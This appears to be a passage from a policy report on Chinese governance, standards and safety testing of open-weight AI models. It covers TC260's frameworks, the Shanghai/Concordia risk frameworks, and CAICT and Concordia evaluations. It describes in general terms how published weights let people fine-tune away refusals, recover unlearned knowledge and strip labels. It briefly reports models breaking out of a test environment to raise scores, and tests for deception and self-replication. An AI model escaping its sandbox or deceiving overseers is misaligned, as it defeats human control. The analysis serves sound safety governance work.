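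Version 2.0's advice on weapons goes further, though it also applies to closed models. It warns that extremists might obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and passes them to the model to use in its answer. It again asks developers to exclude such material from training data. This helps when the model would otherwise learn the material in training, but less when a user supplies it in a document. Someone running a downloaded model can connect it to any documents they like.

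The proposed measures against loss of control also fit hosted models better than downloaded ones. TC260 suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. A company can build these into its own service, but whoever runs a downloaded copy can disable them.

It is hard to say how much of this came from R1's openness. Jiang (2025) reports in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* that the preface to version 2.0 attributes the update to breakthroughs "beyond expectation", including high-performance reasoning models. R1 was both a reasoning model and an open one, so either quality could have prompted the revision. The warning about criminals training their own models is the best evidence that openness had a separate effect, since criminals cannot retrain a closed model in the same way. The longer passages on weapons and loss of control could equally be a response to models'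 growing capabilities.

### Version 3.0 on open and closed models

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) discusses both closed and open models under the heading of unreliable safety mechanisms. The company behind a closed model designs its safeguards alone. The rules are opaque, hard for outsiders to audit and impossible for users to adjust, and the safeguards may misjudge a situation. With an open model, people may remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and nobody can update or repair all the copies at once.

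Both sets of faults come from who controls the safeguards. A hospital may want to loosen a closed model's refusals so that doctors can ask about lethal doses, but the company will not let it. With an open model, the hospital can loosen the refusals itself, but so can someone planning to poison a person. TC260 presents both arrangements as having drawbacks and does not say which is worse.

Pairing the problems of open and closed models is fair as a description, but it may make them look more alike than they are. A company can correct a closed model's bad rules later, but a dangerous open model stays in circulation. The pairing also suits China, whose companies publish many of their best models while their main American rivals keep theirs closed.

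Even so, Version 3.0's sentence about repairs is the clearest sign in any of the three versions that openness itself affected official thinking. Version 2.0 may have warned about criminals only because it was listing every possible abuse of AI. Version 3.0 identifies the property of published weights that defeats ordinary safety plans, which is that the developer cannot fix every copy.

Open models are still a small part of version 3.0. The preface, which does not mention them, attributes the revision to progress on long tasks and memory, more capable agents, automated cyberattacks, and signs that AI is starting to improve itself. An appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up nine pages of the Chinese text. When CCTV asked Wen what set this version apart, he spoke about agents.

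The passages on hacking apply whether or not a model's weights are public. TC260 warns that attackers can now run complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that defences based on fixed rules may fail. It also describes models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. A rule that covers both open and closed models is probably a response to capability, and by that standard most of what is new in version 3.0 responds to more capable models.

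### Prohibited uses of downloaded models

Version 3.0 appears to go further than earlier versions in addressing people who download models. In the CCTV interview with Wen, the presenter said that the framework strengthens the security of the open-source ecosystem and supply chain, and sets out prohibited acts and red lines for downloading and using open models. The presenter did not list the acts, and Wen answered in general terms that the strictness of safety measures should match the level of risk. The news site Huaqiao Wang reprinted the interview under a title that translates as *News 1+1: AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!* (2026).

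Prohibitions of this kind could have some effect inside China. A state bank that adapts an open model may copy them into its internal rules, and a cloud company may write them into its contracts and close the accounts of customers who break them. A regulator could cite them after an accident. They would have much less effect on criminals or on anonymous users abroad, who have no reason to read Chinese guidance. Still, they are a change from the advice to the public in version 1.0, which was to choose reputable products and read the terms of service. That advice treated the public as customers and overlooked people who have the model weights themselves.

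"Open-source security" in these texts often means protecting Chinese users of technology, whereas frontier safety agendas are mostly concerned with misuse. Version 3.0 lists hidden backdoors and other defects in the frameworks, code libraries and plug-ins that developers use. Under supply-chain security, it warns that certain countries use export controls to cut off chips, software and services. A promise to strengthen the security of the open-source ecosystem could therefore lead to much work on backdoors and very little on biological weapons.

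The requests to companies have the opposite weakness, because they depend on the developer staying in control. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses on These Aspects* (2026, title translated), a report on China National Radio's website, says companies should build safety into every step from design to withdrawal. The publisher of an open model can fully follow this advice only until release.

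### How the framework grades risk

Version 1.0 called for grading AI systems by their features, functions and uses, and for registering those above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning power. It did not define the grades. Version 2.0 added a five-level scale, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. The grade depends on how intelligent the system is, what it is used for and how widely it is used. Version 3.0 keeps these three factors and calls for safety measures that match the grade.

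This grading works well enough for a finished product. A chatbot that recommends films to a few thousand people would get a low grade, and a system that helps run a national power grid would get a high one. The grading works badly for newly released weights, which have no particular use yet because thousands of people will decide separately what to do with them. The developer also cannot measure how widely people use the model, since many copies will run on private machines.

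That leaves intelligence as the only factor that anyone can judge before release. None of the three factors covers whether people can download the model, so an open model and a closed one with the same abilities could get the same grade, even though only the closed one can be withdrawn after release. A lower danger threshold for open models would have been good evidence that TC260 had changed its approach because of them. The named factors don't set one, but TC260 or a sector's regulator could still add it when they turn the scale into detailed rules.

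### From the framework to standards

On 20 March 2026 TC260 set up a dedicated AI Safety Working Group (WG9). Previously, a group that also covered quantum computing and other new technologies handled most of TC260's AI safety work. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, the chair is Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the vice-chairs come from CAICT, the computer emergency response centre, a police research institute and a state security-testing centre. At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising one another's test results.

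A group led by the head of a frontier research institute might be expected to take up the question of open weights. The priorities that TC260 published on 4 April were more practical:

- grading the security of AI applications;
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is;
- services that imitate human companions;
- the safety of agents;
- guardrails;
- data security and personal information.

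No standard on the list covers when a developer may publish weights, what it must test first, or what platforms should do about copies with their safeguards removed. Some could still affect open models indirectly. For example, the grading standard might require a hospital to test an open model before using it. A guardrail standard could require Chinese companies to put filters around the open models they host, but users who run the weights themselves could leave the filters out.

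Other TC260 documents from the period also focus more on using AI than on releasing it. A week after version 2.0, the committee issued an emergency response guide that classifies and grades AI incidents but does not explicitly address frontier risks. In January 2026, TC260's secretariat circulated a draft guide to the safety of AI applications. Two of China's largest banks and the information centres of the health and education authorities helped draft it, and these organisations mostly need to know how to deploy a model safely.

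TC260 can move quickly when it considers a problem urgent. OpenClaw, an AI agent, spread so fast in China in early 2026 that the industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February. By April, TC260 had drafted a guide to installing, configuring, using and removing it. More than a year after R1, the committee had announced no comparable guide for developers who publish weights. This is more likely because officials did not see release as an urgent problem, or did not want to burden a practice the government was promoting, than because TC260's procedures are slow.

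A simpler obstacle may have been that the January 2025 standards plan was meant to carry out version 1.0, which did not treat open models as a risk. As of April 2026, TC260 had not updated the plan for version 2.0, although Concordia AI expected this to be among the working group's first tasks. A new plan might include a standard on open weights. Until TC260 writes such a standard, there is no obvious way for the framework's warnings about open weights to become rules that companies follow.

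Testing also lagged. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, which helped draft version 3.0, told state media days after its release that China still urgently needed routine professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components and to measure the strength of guardrails. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system combining companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Wang's remark suggests that much of that system did not yet exist.

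For these reasons, the new wording does not show that anyone handles open models differently. TC260 revises the framework every year and adds whatever has recently caused concern, which takes little effort and obliges nobody to act. Official language can also enter it quickly. Version 3.0's principle on preventing loss of control calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, the same list Xi Jinping gave in Shanghai two months earlier. None of the three versions required developers to do more testing before releasing a model than they already did.

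The framework is good evidence of what Chinese officials and experts now accept. By September 2026 an official text acknowledged that people can strip an open model of its safeguards and that its developer cannot repair every copy. A company or institute could cite that text to defend a more cautious release. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI went into more detail than the framework on which capabilities are too dangerous, and DeepSeek itself set the tiers for releasing weights that appeared in December 2026.

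## Risk frameworks and technical research at Chinese institutes

Chinese specialists have described the effects of publishing weights in much more detail than TC260 has. Most of that detail is in one document from November 2026, nearly two years after R1. Most of the technical remedies it discusses come from researchers outside China.

### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, in July 2025. AI45Lab's *Publications*, the laboratory's list of safety documents, gives the framework's six stages: risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance.

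*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) uses version 1.0 of the framework to assess existing models in seven areas: cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The first three mainly concern misuse by people. The other four are forms of loss of control, which releasing a model's weights does not clearly make worse, so more than half of the list would still be relevant if every Chinese model were closed.

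Under the framework, developers judge a danger by the environment a model runs in, the source of the threat and the capability that makes the harm possible. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws becomes more dangerous if someone connects it to a power company's network, if a criminal gives it instructions, or if it can exploit the flaws as well as find them.

Developers then compare the result with red lines, which mark outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which give early warning that a model is approaching a red line. A model in the green zone can go into routine use. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both.

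Version 2.0 followed in July 2026. It keeps the six stages and the coloured lines, and has red lines for cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), nearly all the frontier safety policies that AI companies have published also set triggers for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

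### The yellow zone and published weights

In the yellow zone, both versions rely on the developer keeping control of the model. Version 1.0 called for controlled deployment. Version 2.0, as Tse and colleagues describe it, recommends checking who the customers are, restricting API inputs and outputs, and overseeing where and how people deploy the model. A developer who publishes the weights gives up all three of these controls.

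Eighteen months after R1, the most detailed Chinese framework on frontier risk gave little guidance to a company that wanted to publish a worrying but not clearly unacceptable model. The green and red zones are easier to apply to open weights, because one means publishing the model and the other means withholding it.

Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote the Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework, published in November 2026, as a companion to version 2.0. It goes through the same six stages, identifies the steps that depend on the developer's control, and proposes substitutes. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute whose director chairs TC260's AI safety group, co-wrote version 2.0 but not the companion. The laboratory may well agree with the companion's proposals, but so far they have the backing of one independent organisation and one company, not of the laboratory.

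### What a developer should do before publishing

Unlike TC260's framework, the companion sets a lower danger threshold for open models. Tse and colleagues argue that a capability tolerable in a hosted model may be too dangerous in a published one, because more people can use it, in more settings, without monitoring. They would judge a hosted model as the company runs it, with its refusals and monitoring in place, and a published model by the most that a well-resourced group could get it to do after further training.

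They do not say how much lower the threshold should be. They adopt the lines from version 2.0 and ask developers for an overall judgement based on version 1.0's three factors and a fourth they add, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. This gives a company that is keen to publish its model wide latitude to decide that the model does not cross the line.

The fourth factor is also awkward to apply. Tse and colleagues accept that the same model could be above the threshold for one society and below it for another. But weights uploaded in Beijing can be downloaded in any country, including those where nobody checks orders for synthetic DNA. A cautious developer would presumably have to plan for the least prepared country, which would rule out many more releases than planning for China or the United States. The companion leaves open whether developers should do this. It also suggests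 that thresholds for open models could rise as outside developers find faults and build defences, which is plausible for software but less so for pathogens.

The checks begin before training, when developers should estimate the "safety gap", the difference between what a model will do with its safeguards intact and what it will do without them. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that this gap widens as models get bigger, so a company that released last year's model without trouble cannot assume that a larger one will be as safe to release.

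Tse and colleagues recommend that, before release, developers simulate attacks on the weights themselves, give auditors full access to the model's internals, and compare the results with existing open and closed models. They consider worst-case testing after hostile fine-tuning necessary because ordinary question-and-answer tests show only the minimum that a determined person could extract. They also want developers to test again after any material change in the training data, later stages of training, model design, tools or release method. A company that tested a model as a hosted service would therefore need to test it again before uploading the weights.

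A developer may publish a green-zone model in full only if the remaining risk is acceptable even from copies stripped of their safeguards. For a yellow-zone model, the companion recommends staged release, access for vetted researchers, or an API service while the developer considers whether to publish the weights. A red-zone model stays unpublished. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can only help others defend themselves.

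Tse and colleagues cite Z.ai's own GLM-5.3, released in stages from August 2026, as an example of the middle course. Staging makes sense for a model that is good at hacking, because defenders can use the extra weeks to find and repair flaws before attackers have the weights. But the weights are just as capable once released, and defenses against biological weapons usually cannot be put in place in a few weeks.

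### Which safeguards survive publication

The usual safeguards fare very differently once people have downloaded the model:

| Measure | On the company's own service | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Checking who the users are | The company can turn people away | Only download platforms and hosting firms can check |
| Filtering requests and answers | The company controls the filters | Anyone running a copy can switch them off |
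| Watching for misuse | The company sees how people use the model | The company sees only public copies and indirect signs |
| Going back to an earlier version | Takes effect for everyone | Takes effect only for those who choose to switch |
| Training the model to refuse | Filters can back it up | Further training can remove it |
| Making a trained model forget | Filters can back it up | The knowledge often comes back |
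| Keeping dangerous material out of training | The model never learns it | Lasts best, but users can supply the material themselves |
| Marking output as AI-generated | The company can mark everything | Users can leave out or remove the marks |

Tse and colleagues have the most confidence in filtering the training data. In the studies they cite, models that never saw the dangerous material resisted hostile fine-tuning far better than models that developers patched after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But researchers do not yet know which training material produces which ability, or how to find all the relevant material in a very large collection. A company could remove every paper on a particular toxin and still train a model that works out the missing steps from general chemistry.

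Making a finished model forget knowledge, known as unlearning, takes less compute because it does not require training a new model, but it has proved fragile. In work that Tse and colleagues cite, researchers recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge by fine-tuning models on as few as ten unrelated examples. A capable model can also regain the knowledge from text in a prompt.

A newer idea is to confine a dangerous skill to a separate part of the model from the start of training, then leave that part out of the published weights. Anthropic described one such method in July 2026, though it has so far been shown only at small scale. If it works on large models, it would suit Chinese companies because they could publish a model that is useful to most biologists and offer the most dangerous part only to vetted customers on their own service.

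Open weights also weaken China's standards on labelling AI-generated content, which are already in force. The standards work best when a company adds the label as its service produces the text or image. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can skip the label, and can often remove a mark built into the weights by fine-tuning or editing. That makes it harder to trace a faked video of an official back to its source.

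Marks in a model's weights can help investigators trace an altered copy to the original model. Users can also defeat these marks with some effort, but the marks make anonymous misuse harder. Tse and colleagues see the platforms that distribute and host models, such as Hugging Face, GitHub and Alibaba's ModelScope, as the main place left to check users and watch for abuse. Chinese regulators could impose duties on ModelScope fairly easily but have much less power over the two American platforms, and no platform can delete copies that users have already downloaded.

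Most of these measures therefore either fail or become the responsibility of someone other than the developer. The companion acknowledges this and says developers should report wider uncertainty for a published model than for a hosted one.

### How the companion came about

The companion exists almost entirely because developers cannot monitor or recall published weights, which makes it the clearest case so far of openness changing how Chinese specialists approach risk.

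This work began before R1, although R1 and the releases that followed made the subject more pressing. Concordia AI, the organisation most responsible for the companion, published a report on responsible open-sourcing of foundation models in April 2024, nine months before R1. The 2025 edition of its annual survey, *State of AI Safety in China*, covered proposals for developers to set up open-source governance committees, assess security before release and prepare emergency plans.

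Foreign researchers also helped shape it. In early 2026, Concordia AI organised a workshop on managing the risks of open weights with Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, at a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Casper led the 2026 study of technical problems with open weights. Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped develop the argument for judging a release by its marginal risk. The newsletter AI Safety in China mentions the workshop in one sentence and reports no outcomes.

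The companion's acknowledgements include the participants in that workshop and in a second one, which Concordia AI held in Shanghai in July with FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Casper also commented on the text. The companion's two main kinds of pre-release test, worst-case analysis and marginal-risk analysis, closely match the two guests' earlier work. Casper had also worked with Brian Tse, the companion's first-named author, on *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The companion is thus partly a Chinese adaptation of an international research agenda, as well as a domestic response to Chinese releases.

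Greater capability was probably also a factor. Z.ai described GLM-5.3's cyber skills as "emergent" in its announcement, and it attributed the staged release to dual-use risk (the same skills can serve defenders and attackers). Losing control over the weights of a weaker model would have mattered much less.

### CnAISDA

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that leading Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The launch came about three weeks after R1's release, too soon for R1 to have prompted it. The network's Chinese name translates as the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, with "development" before "safety". Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), who studied the network for the Carnegie Endowment, expect it to influence discussion of frontier risk in China and abroad, depending on how it handles domestic challenges and geopolitical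 tension.

Much of its visible work has been bringing people together. On 26 July 2025, it hosted the session on AI development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), from the Chinese security site Secrss, names four winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, among the attendees. It lists the main subjects as safe development, the gap between countries with and without advanced AI, and international cooperation.

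CAICT, a member of the network, presented voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies at the session, together with representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research centre for the information industry. The commitments expanded on an industry alliance's commitments of December 2024. CAICT highlighted two additions, one on international cooperation and one on preventing frontier risks. Neither is specific to published weights. CAICT also promised to follow up with public disclosure and testing.

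Loss of control got more attention than open weights at that year's conference. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, warned that AI systems might escape control by improving themselves. Nearby, Chinese and foreign scientists signed a statement calling for red lines and research on systems that are safe by design.

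Concordia AI listed open weights first among the main topics of its safety forum at the July 2026 conference, where the speakers included Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. This is decent evidence that open weights had become a more prominent topic over the previous year, at least among people who attend such forums. CnAISDA's part in the change is unclear, since its member institutions do the research and it does not necessarily direct them.

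### The Beijing institutes

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance works mainly on making and testing safer models. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), its set of tests for frontier risks, lists the institute's partners, which include an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. "Superalignment" means keeping AI systems in line with human intentions after they become more capable than people, which is a problem whether or not developers publish their models' weights.

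The institute addressed open models more directly in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a November 2026 report for the World Internet Conference. The conference is a China-based body that brings together governments, companies and researchers. Zeng Yi, who leads the Beijing institute, directed the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The contributors include staff of CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, MiniMax and Tencent, several of which publish open models.

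The report proposes five tasks for international cooperation, including better governance of agents and open models. This task aims to detect risks promptly, match the response to their severity, and trace who is responsible. Tracing responsibility is especially hard for open weights, because a harmful model may have been built by a developer, altered by an anonymous person and hosted by a firm in three different countries.

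The report also measured how prepared 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements in the areas covered by one indicator, which combines data governance, supply-chain security and the open-source ecosystem. That suggests China is not unusual in lacking firm rules, but the indicator is too broad to show how many countries have a plan for dangerous open weights.

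Some of the advice fits hosted systems better than open models. For dangers that would be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference recommends testing models before deployment, setting thresholds in advance, and keeping people able to take over, reduce a system's functions, restore an earlier version or shut it down. The publisher of an open model can do only the first two. Concordia AI and Z.ai found the same gap in version 2.0, and it remained in a prominent Chinese-led report published the month their companion came out.

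### Technical research on open-weight safeguards

Research on the safeguards that would help most still comes largely from outside China. The three studies that Tse and colleagues cite in support of filtering training data come from Carnegie Mellon University, Anthropic, and a team from the open research group EleutherAI and UK AISI. The methods they cite for making safeguards harder to remove come mainly from North American groups. They also recommend testing altered models as OpenAI did for its open-weight release in August 2025. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, then compared it with other open and closed models to estimate how much risk its release would add.

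Chinese researchers have contributed more to describing the problem. In 2024, Yi, Ye and colleagues, most of them at institutions in China, published *On the Vulnerability of Safety Alignment in Open-Access LLMs*. It found that attackers can have a model write the harmful examples that undo its own safety training. A rule against sharing such examples would therefore achieve little. The paper came out five months before R1, so Chinese work on the weakness of open models' refusals was not a response to DeepSeek either.

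A May 2026 paper by Xu, Ye and colleagues, whose authors include researchers at Peking University, examines what happens to usage rules when people modify a model and upload the result. Tse and colleagues conclude from it that restrictions on an original model do not reliably carry over to its descendants. For example, a developer might forbid military use in its licence, but someone else could publish an adapted version without that clause, and a third person could then build on that version in good faith. Prohibitions like those in TC260's version 3.0 would have the same problem, since they work only if the people who use or adapt later versions know about them.

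Companies have done some of the practical work. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard, a model that checks requests and answers for dangerous content, along with its weights, a technical report and tests. A school that runs an open model can add it at little cost. It makes accidents and casual misuse less likely, but it will not stop a criminal, who can leave it out. In its *Nature* paper on R1 the same month, DeepSeek acknowledged the more serious problem that better reasoning makes a model's harmful advice more practical if someone gets past the refusals.

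Shanghai AI Laboratory has focused much of its effort on measuring and defending against frontier risk. Version 1.5 of its technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added 17 difficult scenarios to its tests of autonomous hacking. It also introduced a method that repairs software flaws automatically by setting attack against defence. Because a repaired flaw stays repaired whichever model an attacker uses, the method may reduce the risks of open weights more than its description suggests, although it does not help keep a published model's refusals in place.

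In the longer term, cryptography might let a developer distribute a model that runs only with permission. Tse and colleagues cite a December 2025 talk by Wang Xiaoyun, one of China's best-known cryptographers, on mathematical limits that outsiders could verify. Nobody has shown that such methods work on a model of frontier size. A model that required permission would also lose the kind of openness that makes Chinese models attractive to customers who fear losing access.

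Cost may partly explain this pattern. To attack a model's refusals, researchers need only modest computing power and a finished model, which Chinese companies give away. Testing whether filtered data makes a model safer requires training one from scratch, which at frontier scale takes a company's resources. The Chinese companies best placed to do this research are also in the greatest hurry to publish.

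### What paper counts would miss

Concordia AI highlighted some of the other work by Chinese researchers in its newsletters. Its selections included papers on superalignment in early 2025, and papers on safer protein-design models and on measuring AI agents' ability to copy themselves that autumn. The protein research is relevant to biological misuse, while superalignment and self-replication concern loss of control.

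The *State of AI Safety in China* reports cover this research from year to year, and the second recent edition came out on 14 July 2026. But the number of papers on alignment, content safety and open weights would be a poor measure of whether the agenda changed. A paper on teaching models to refuse harmful requests would normally count as alignment, even though its method might fail as soon as someone fine-tuned the model. Work on repairing software protects people against misuse of open models, but it would count as cybersecurity.

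Paper counts also give a minor variation on a known attack the same weight as a safeguard that a company uses in its next release. They omit companies' unpublished work, such as removing dangerous material from training data. Papers like *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, whose authors work in several countries, are also hard to assign to one country. Stronger evidence would be a Chinese developer reporting that it had filtered a frontier model's training data, attacked the finished weights, and used the results to decide whether to release them.

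## How Chinese institutes test open models

Between 2025 and late 2026, CAICT added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, and DeepSeek paid an outside organisation to test its flagship model. Some tests also measured a model without the filters its developer runs on its own service, which is closer to the conditions of open release. But the most detailed of these tested only the weights DeepSeek had published, not retrained versions, which anyone who downloads the model can make.

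### Hosted, bare and altered models

An open model's test results depend on which safeguards are in place. If an evaluator asks the company's hosted service how to make a nerve agent, a filter may block the question or the answer. The published weights come without filters, so the only safeguard is the model's training to refuse. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing, then test how well it can answer.

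Each condition matches a different kind of user. Most people use the hosted service through an app. A hospital that installs the model without adding filters uses the bare weights. A skilled criminal group can alter the weights and upload them for others to use. A good result on the hosted service is therefore no reason to think that a model is safe to publish.

A jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's refusals, is a weaker attack than fine-tuning because it doesn't change the weights. If jailbreaks work on the bare weights, the refusals are clearly inadequate, but fine-tuning may still succeed where jailbreaks fail.

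Safety tests measure how often a model refuses harmful requests or otherwise behaves as its developer intended, and a little fine-tuning can make their results meaningless. Capability tests measure whether the model can do something dangerous, such as break into a test network. Their results hold up better after release because removing refusals does not by itself give the model new skills. The results can still be too low if the model refuses some tasks and the evaluator counts the refusals as failures, or if an attacker later trains the missing skill into the model.

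### DeepSeek's tests of R1

DeepSeek described its safety tests of R1 in its *Nature* paper of September 2025, eight months after it released the weights. The company ran public and in-house benchmarks, tested the model in several languages and tried jailbreaks. It rated R1 alone as moderately safe, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and R1 with the risk-control system used on DeepSeek's own service as considerably safer.

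The higher rating applies to DeepSeek's own service, and the moderate one to the downloaded model run without added filters. Matching GPT-4o is less reassuring for an open model, because OpenAI kept GPT-4o closed and could keep improving its safeguards. DeepSeek acknowledged that fine-tuning could undo a public model's protections, but its ratings cover R1 only before any such fine-tuning.

The paper came out far too late to affect the decision to release R1, but it could help a firm hosting the model decide whether to add its own filters.

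### Shanghai AI Laboratory's test reports

Shanghai AI Laboratory has published two rounds of results under its risk framework. In the July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, every recent frontier model tested fell in the green or yellow zone, below the red lines. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research by AI systems. Most were in the green zone for self-replication and strategic deception, but some reasoning models reached the yellow zone.

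These headline results cover frontier models as a group and don't assess open ones separately. The pattern in self-replication and deception suggests that the laboratory worried mainly about reasoning ability, which open and closed models share. The cyberattack result is more useful to someone deciding whether to publish weights. If a model lacks the skill to carry out a serious attack, removing its refusals should make little difference, but a zone based on the current model cannot rule out that further training might add that skill.

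In the February 2026 edition, the laboratory cut its list of risks from seven areas to five, dropping biological and chemical risks and collusion between AI systems. The remaining areas were cyberattack, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, and self-replication. The laboratory also added harder hacking scenarios, tests of whether language models can persuade one another, and a study of "mis-evolution", in which an agent goes wrong as it expands its own memory and tools.

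The harder hacking scenarios are relevant to open release because they measure what a model can do. Dropping biology and chemistry makes the update less useful for judging open release, since biology is one of the areas where a company most needs a result before it publishes a model's weights. The laboratory may well have continued this work elsewhere, and an update does not have to repeat every earlier test. Still, most of the new material covers agents and how AI systems affect each other, which has little to do with who holds the weights.

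Researchers from the laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also built PACEbench, a test of hacking skill that *AI Safety in China* described in late 2025. They thought existing tests made hacking too easy or artificial. In PACEbench, a model has to find its target among several machines, link one break-in to the next and get past real defences. The seven frontier models they tested could exploit some simple, isolated flaws, but did much worse on networks of several machines. None got past defences such as web application firewalls, which screen the traffic reaching a website.

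PACEbench concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks. A capability test like this suits open models, but the conclusion only holds for the models tested. PACEbench would be most useful to a developer that ran it on a version of each new model with the refusals removed, before uploading the weights.

### CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark

CAICT, the testing body under the industry ministry, launched its AI Safety Benchmark in 2024, covering content safety, resistance to attack and the safety of applications. In 2025, according to *AI Safety in China*, CAICT published results only on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the security of coding models. Its published results thus became narrower in the year that open release became common among leading Chinese developers.

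In November 2025, CAICT published its tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The tests covered both malfunction, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as writing malware. *AI Safety in China* reports that CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high. The results were the most direct Chinese evidence that year on the misuse of open models.

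The models did worst when asked in plain language for malicious code. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40% of more advanced prompt attacks. When CAICT gave them existing code and asked them to rewrite it for a malicious purpose, they resisted in 53.7% of cases. They also made errors when explaining code in words, a task CAICT considered less open to misuse.

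These figures probably understate what a determined attacker could get, since fine-tuning the same models could reduce refusals. But "functional attack code" covers a wide range, from a script that any competent programmer could find online to a tool that exploits an unknown flaw. All 15 models were open, so the ratings do not show whether publishing the models added much to what people could already get from closed models or ordinary hacking tools.

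According to CAICT's accompanying report, foreign evaluations tended to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focused more on whether models complied with domestic laws, policies and values. A developer could therefore test a model extensively for forbidden political content without learning whether it could help someone misuse a pathogen. CAICT gave loss of control from artificial general intelligence a medium-to-low priority because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. The report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

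Less than three months later, CAICT brought frontier risks into the benchmark. Version 2.0, released on 10 February 2026, added three groups of tests:

- frontier safety, which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields;
- safety in particular settings, such as energy, finance and transport;
- the safety of agents and the platforms that run them.

This changed what CAICT, an official testing body, said it would measure, but what it published changed more slowly. Its first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests that CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks, and *AI Safety in China* said it was unclear when CAICT would test for the rest and publish the results.

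CAICT also relies on companies to volunteer. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes an invitation for Chinese companies to register their models for tests in June and July, followed by certificates and published results. A company that expects a bad result can choose not to register. A certificate also suits a hosted product better than an open model, because people who never dealt with CAICT may modify the open model soon after release.

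CAICT has usually published results without naming the models. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, and it lets CAICT report weaknesses without embarrassing them. But downloaders can't tell which models are high risk, so a hospital choosing between two open coding models gains little from the results. Developers also have less reason to fix faults that nobody can trace to them.

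There is little evidence that open weights prompted version 2.0. The new frontier tests cover capability and behaviour, and apply equally to closed models. CAICT said it feared that coding models could make cyberattacks autonomous and widespread, which closed models could also do.

### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI names the models it tests on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform began with a report on the third quarter of 2025 and tracks models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia scores each model on dangerous capabilities and on safety, then combines the two scores into a risk index. A highly capable model that reliably refuses harmful requests can therefore have a similar index to a less capable model that often fails to refuse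 them.

The first report found large differences in safeguards between models. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that only 40% of models scored above 80 on one measure of safeguards, and 20% scored below 60. Only Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT families stayed above 80 across all the tests. On MASK, an honesty benchmark, only four models scored above 80 and 30% scored below 50. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning sign of loss of control, since a dishonest model may misrepresent what it can do or intends to do.

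Combining capability and safety scores into one index makes sense for a closed model, whose safeguards stay in place, but is more misleading for an open one. A closed model and an open model with the same capabilities and refusals can get the same index, even though an attacker can remove the open model's refusals and keep its capabilities. The capability score alone would be a better guide to whether to publish weights.

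Concordia AI published its report on the first quarter of 2026 on 29 May. According to the headline in *AI Safety in China*, the report found that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The improvement is good news for people who use hosted services, but it is less encouraging for open models if it came mainly from better refusals, which someone with the weights could reverse.

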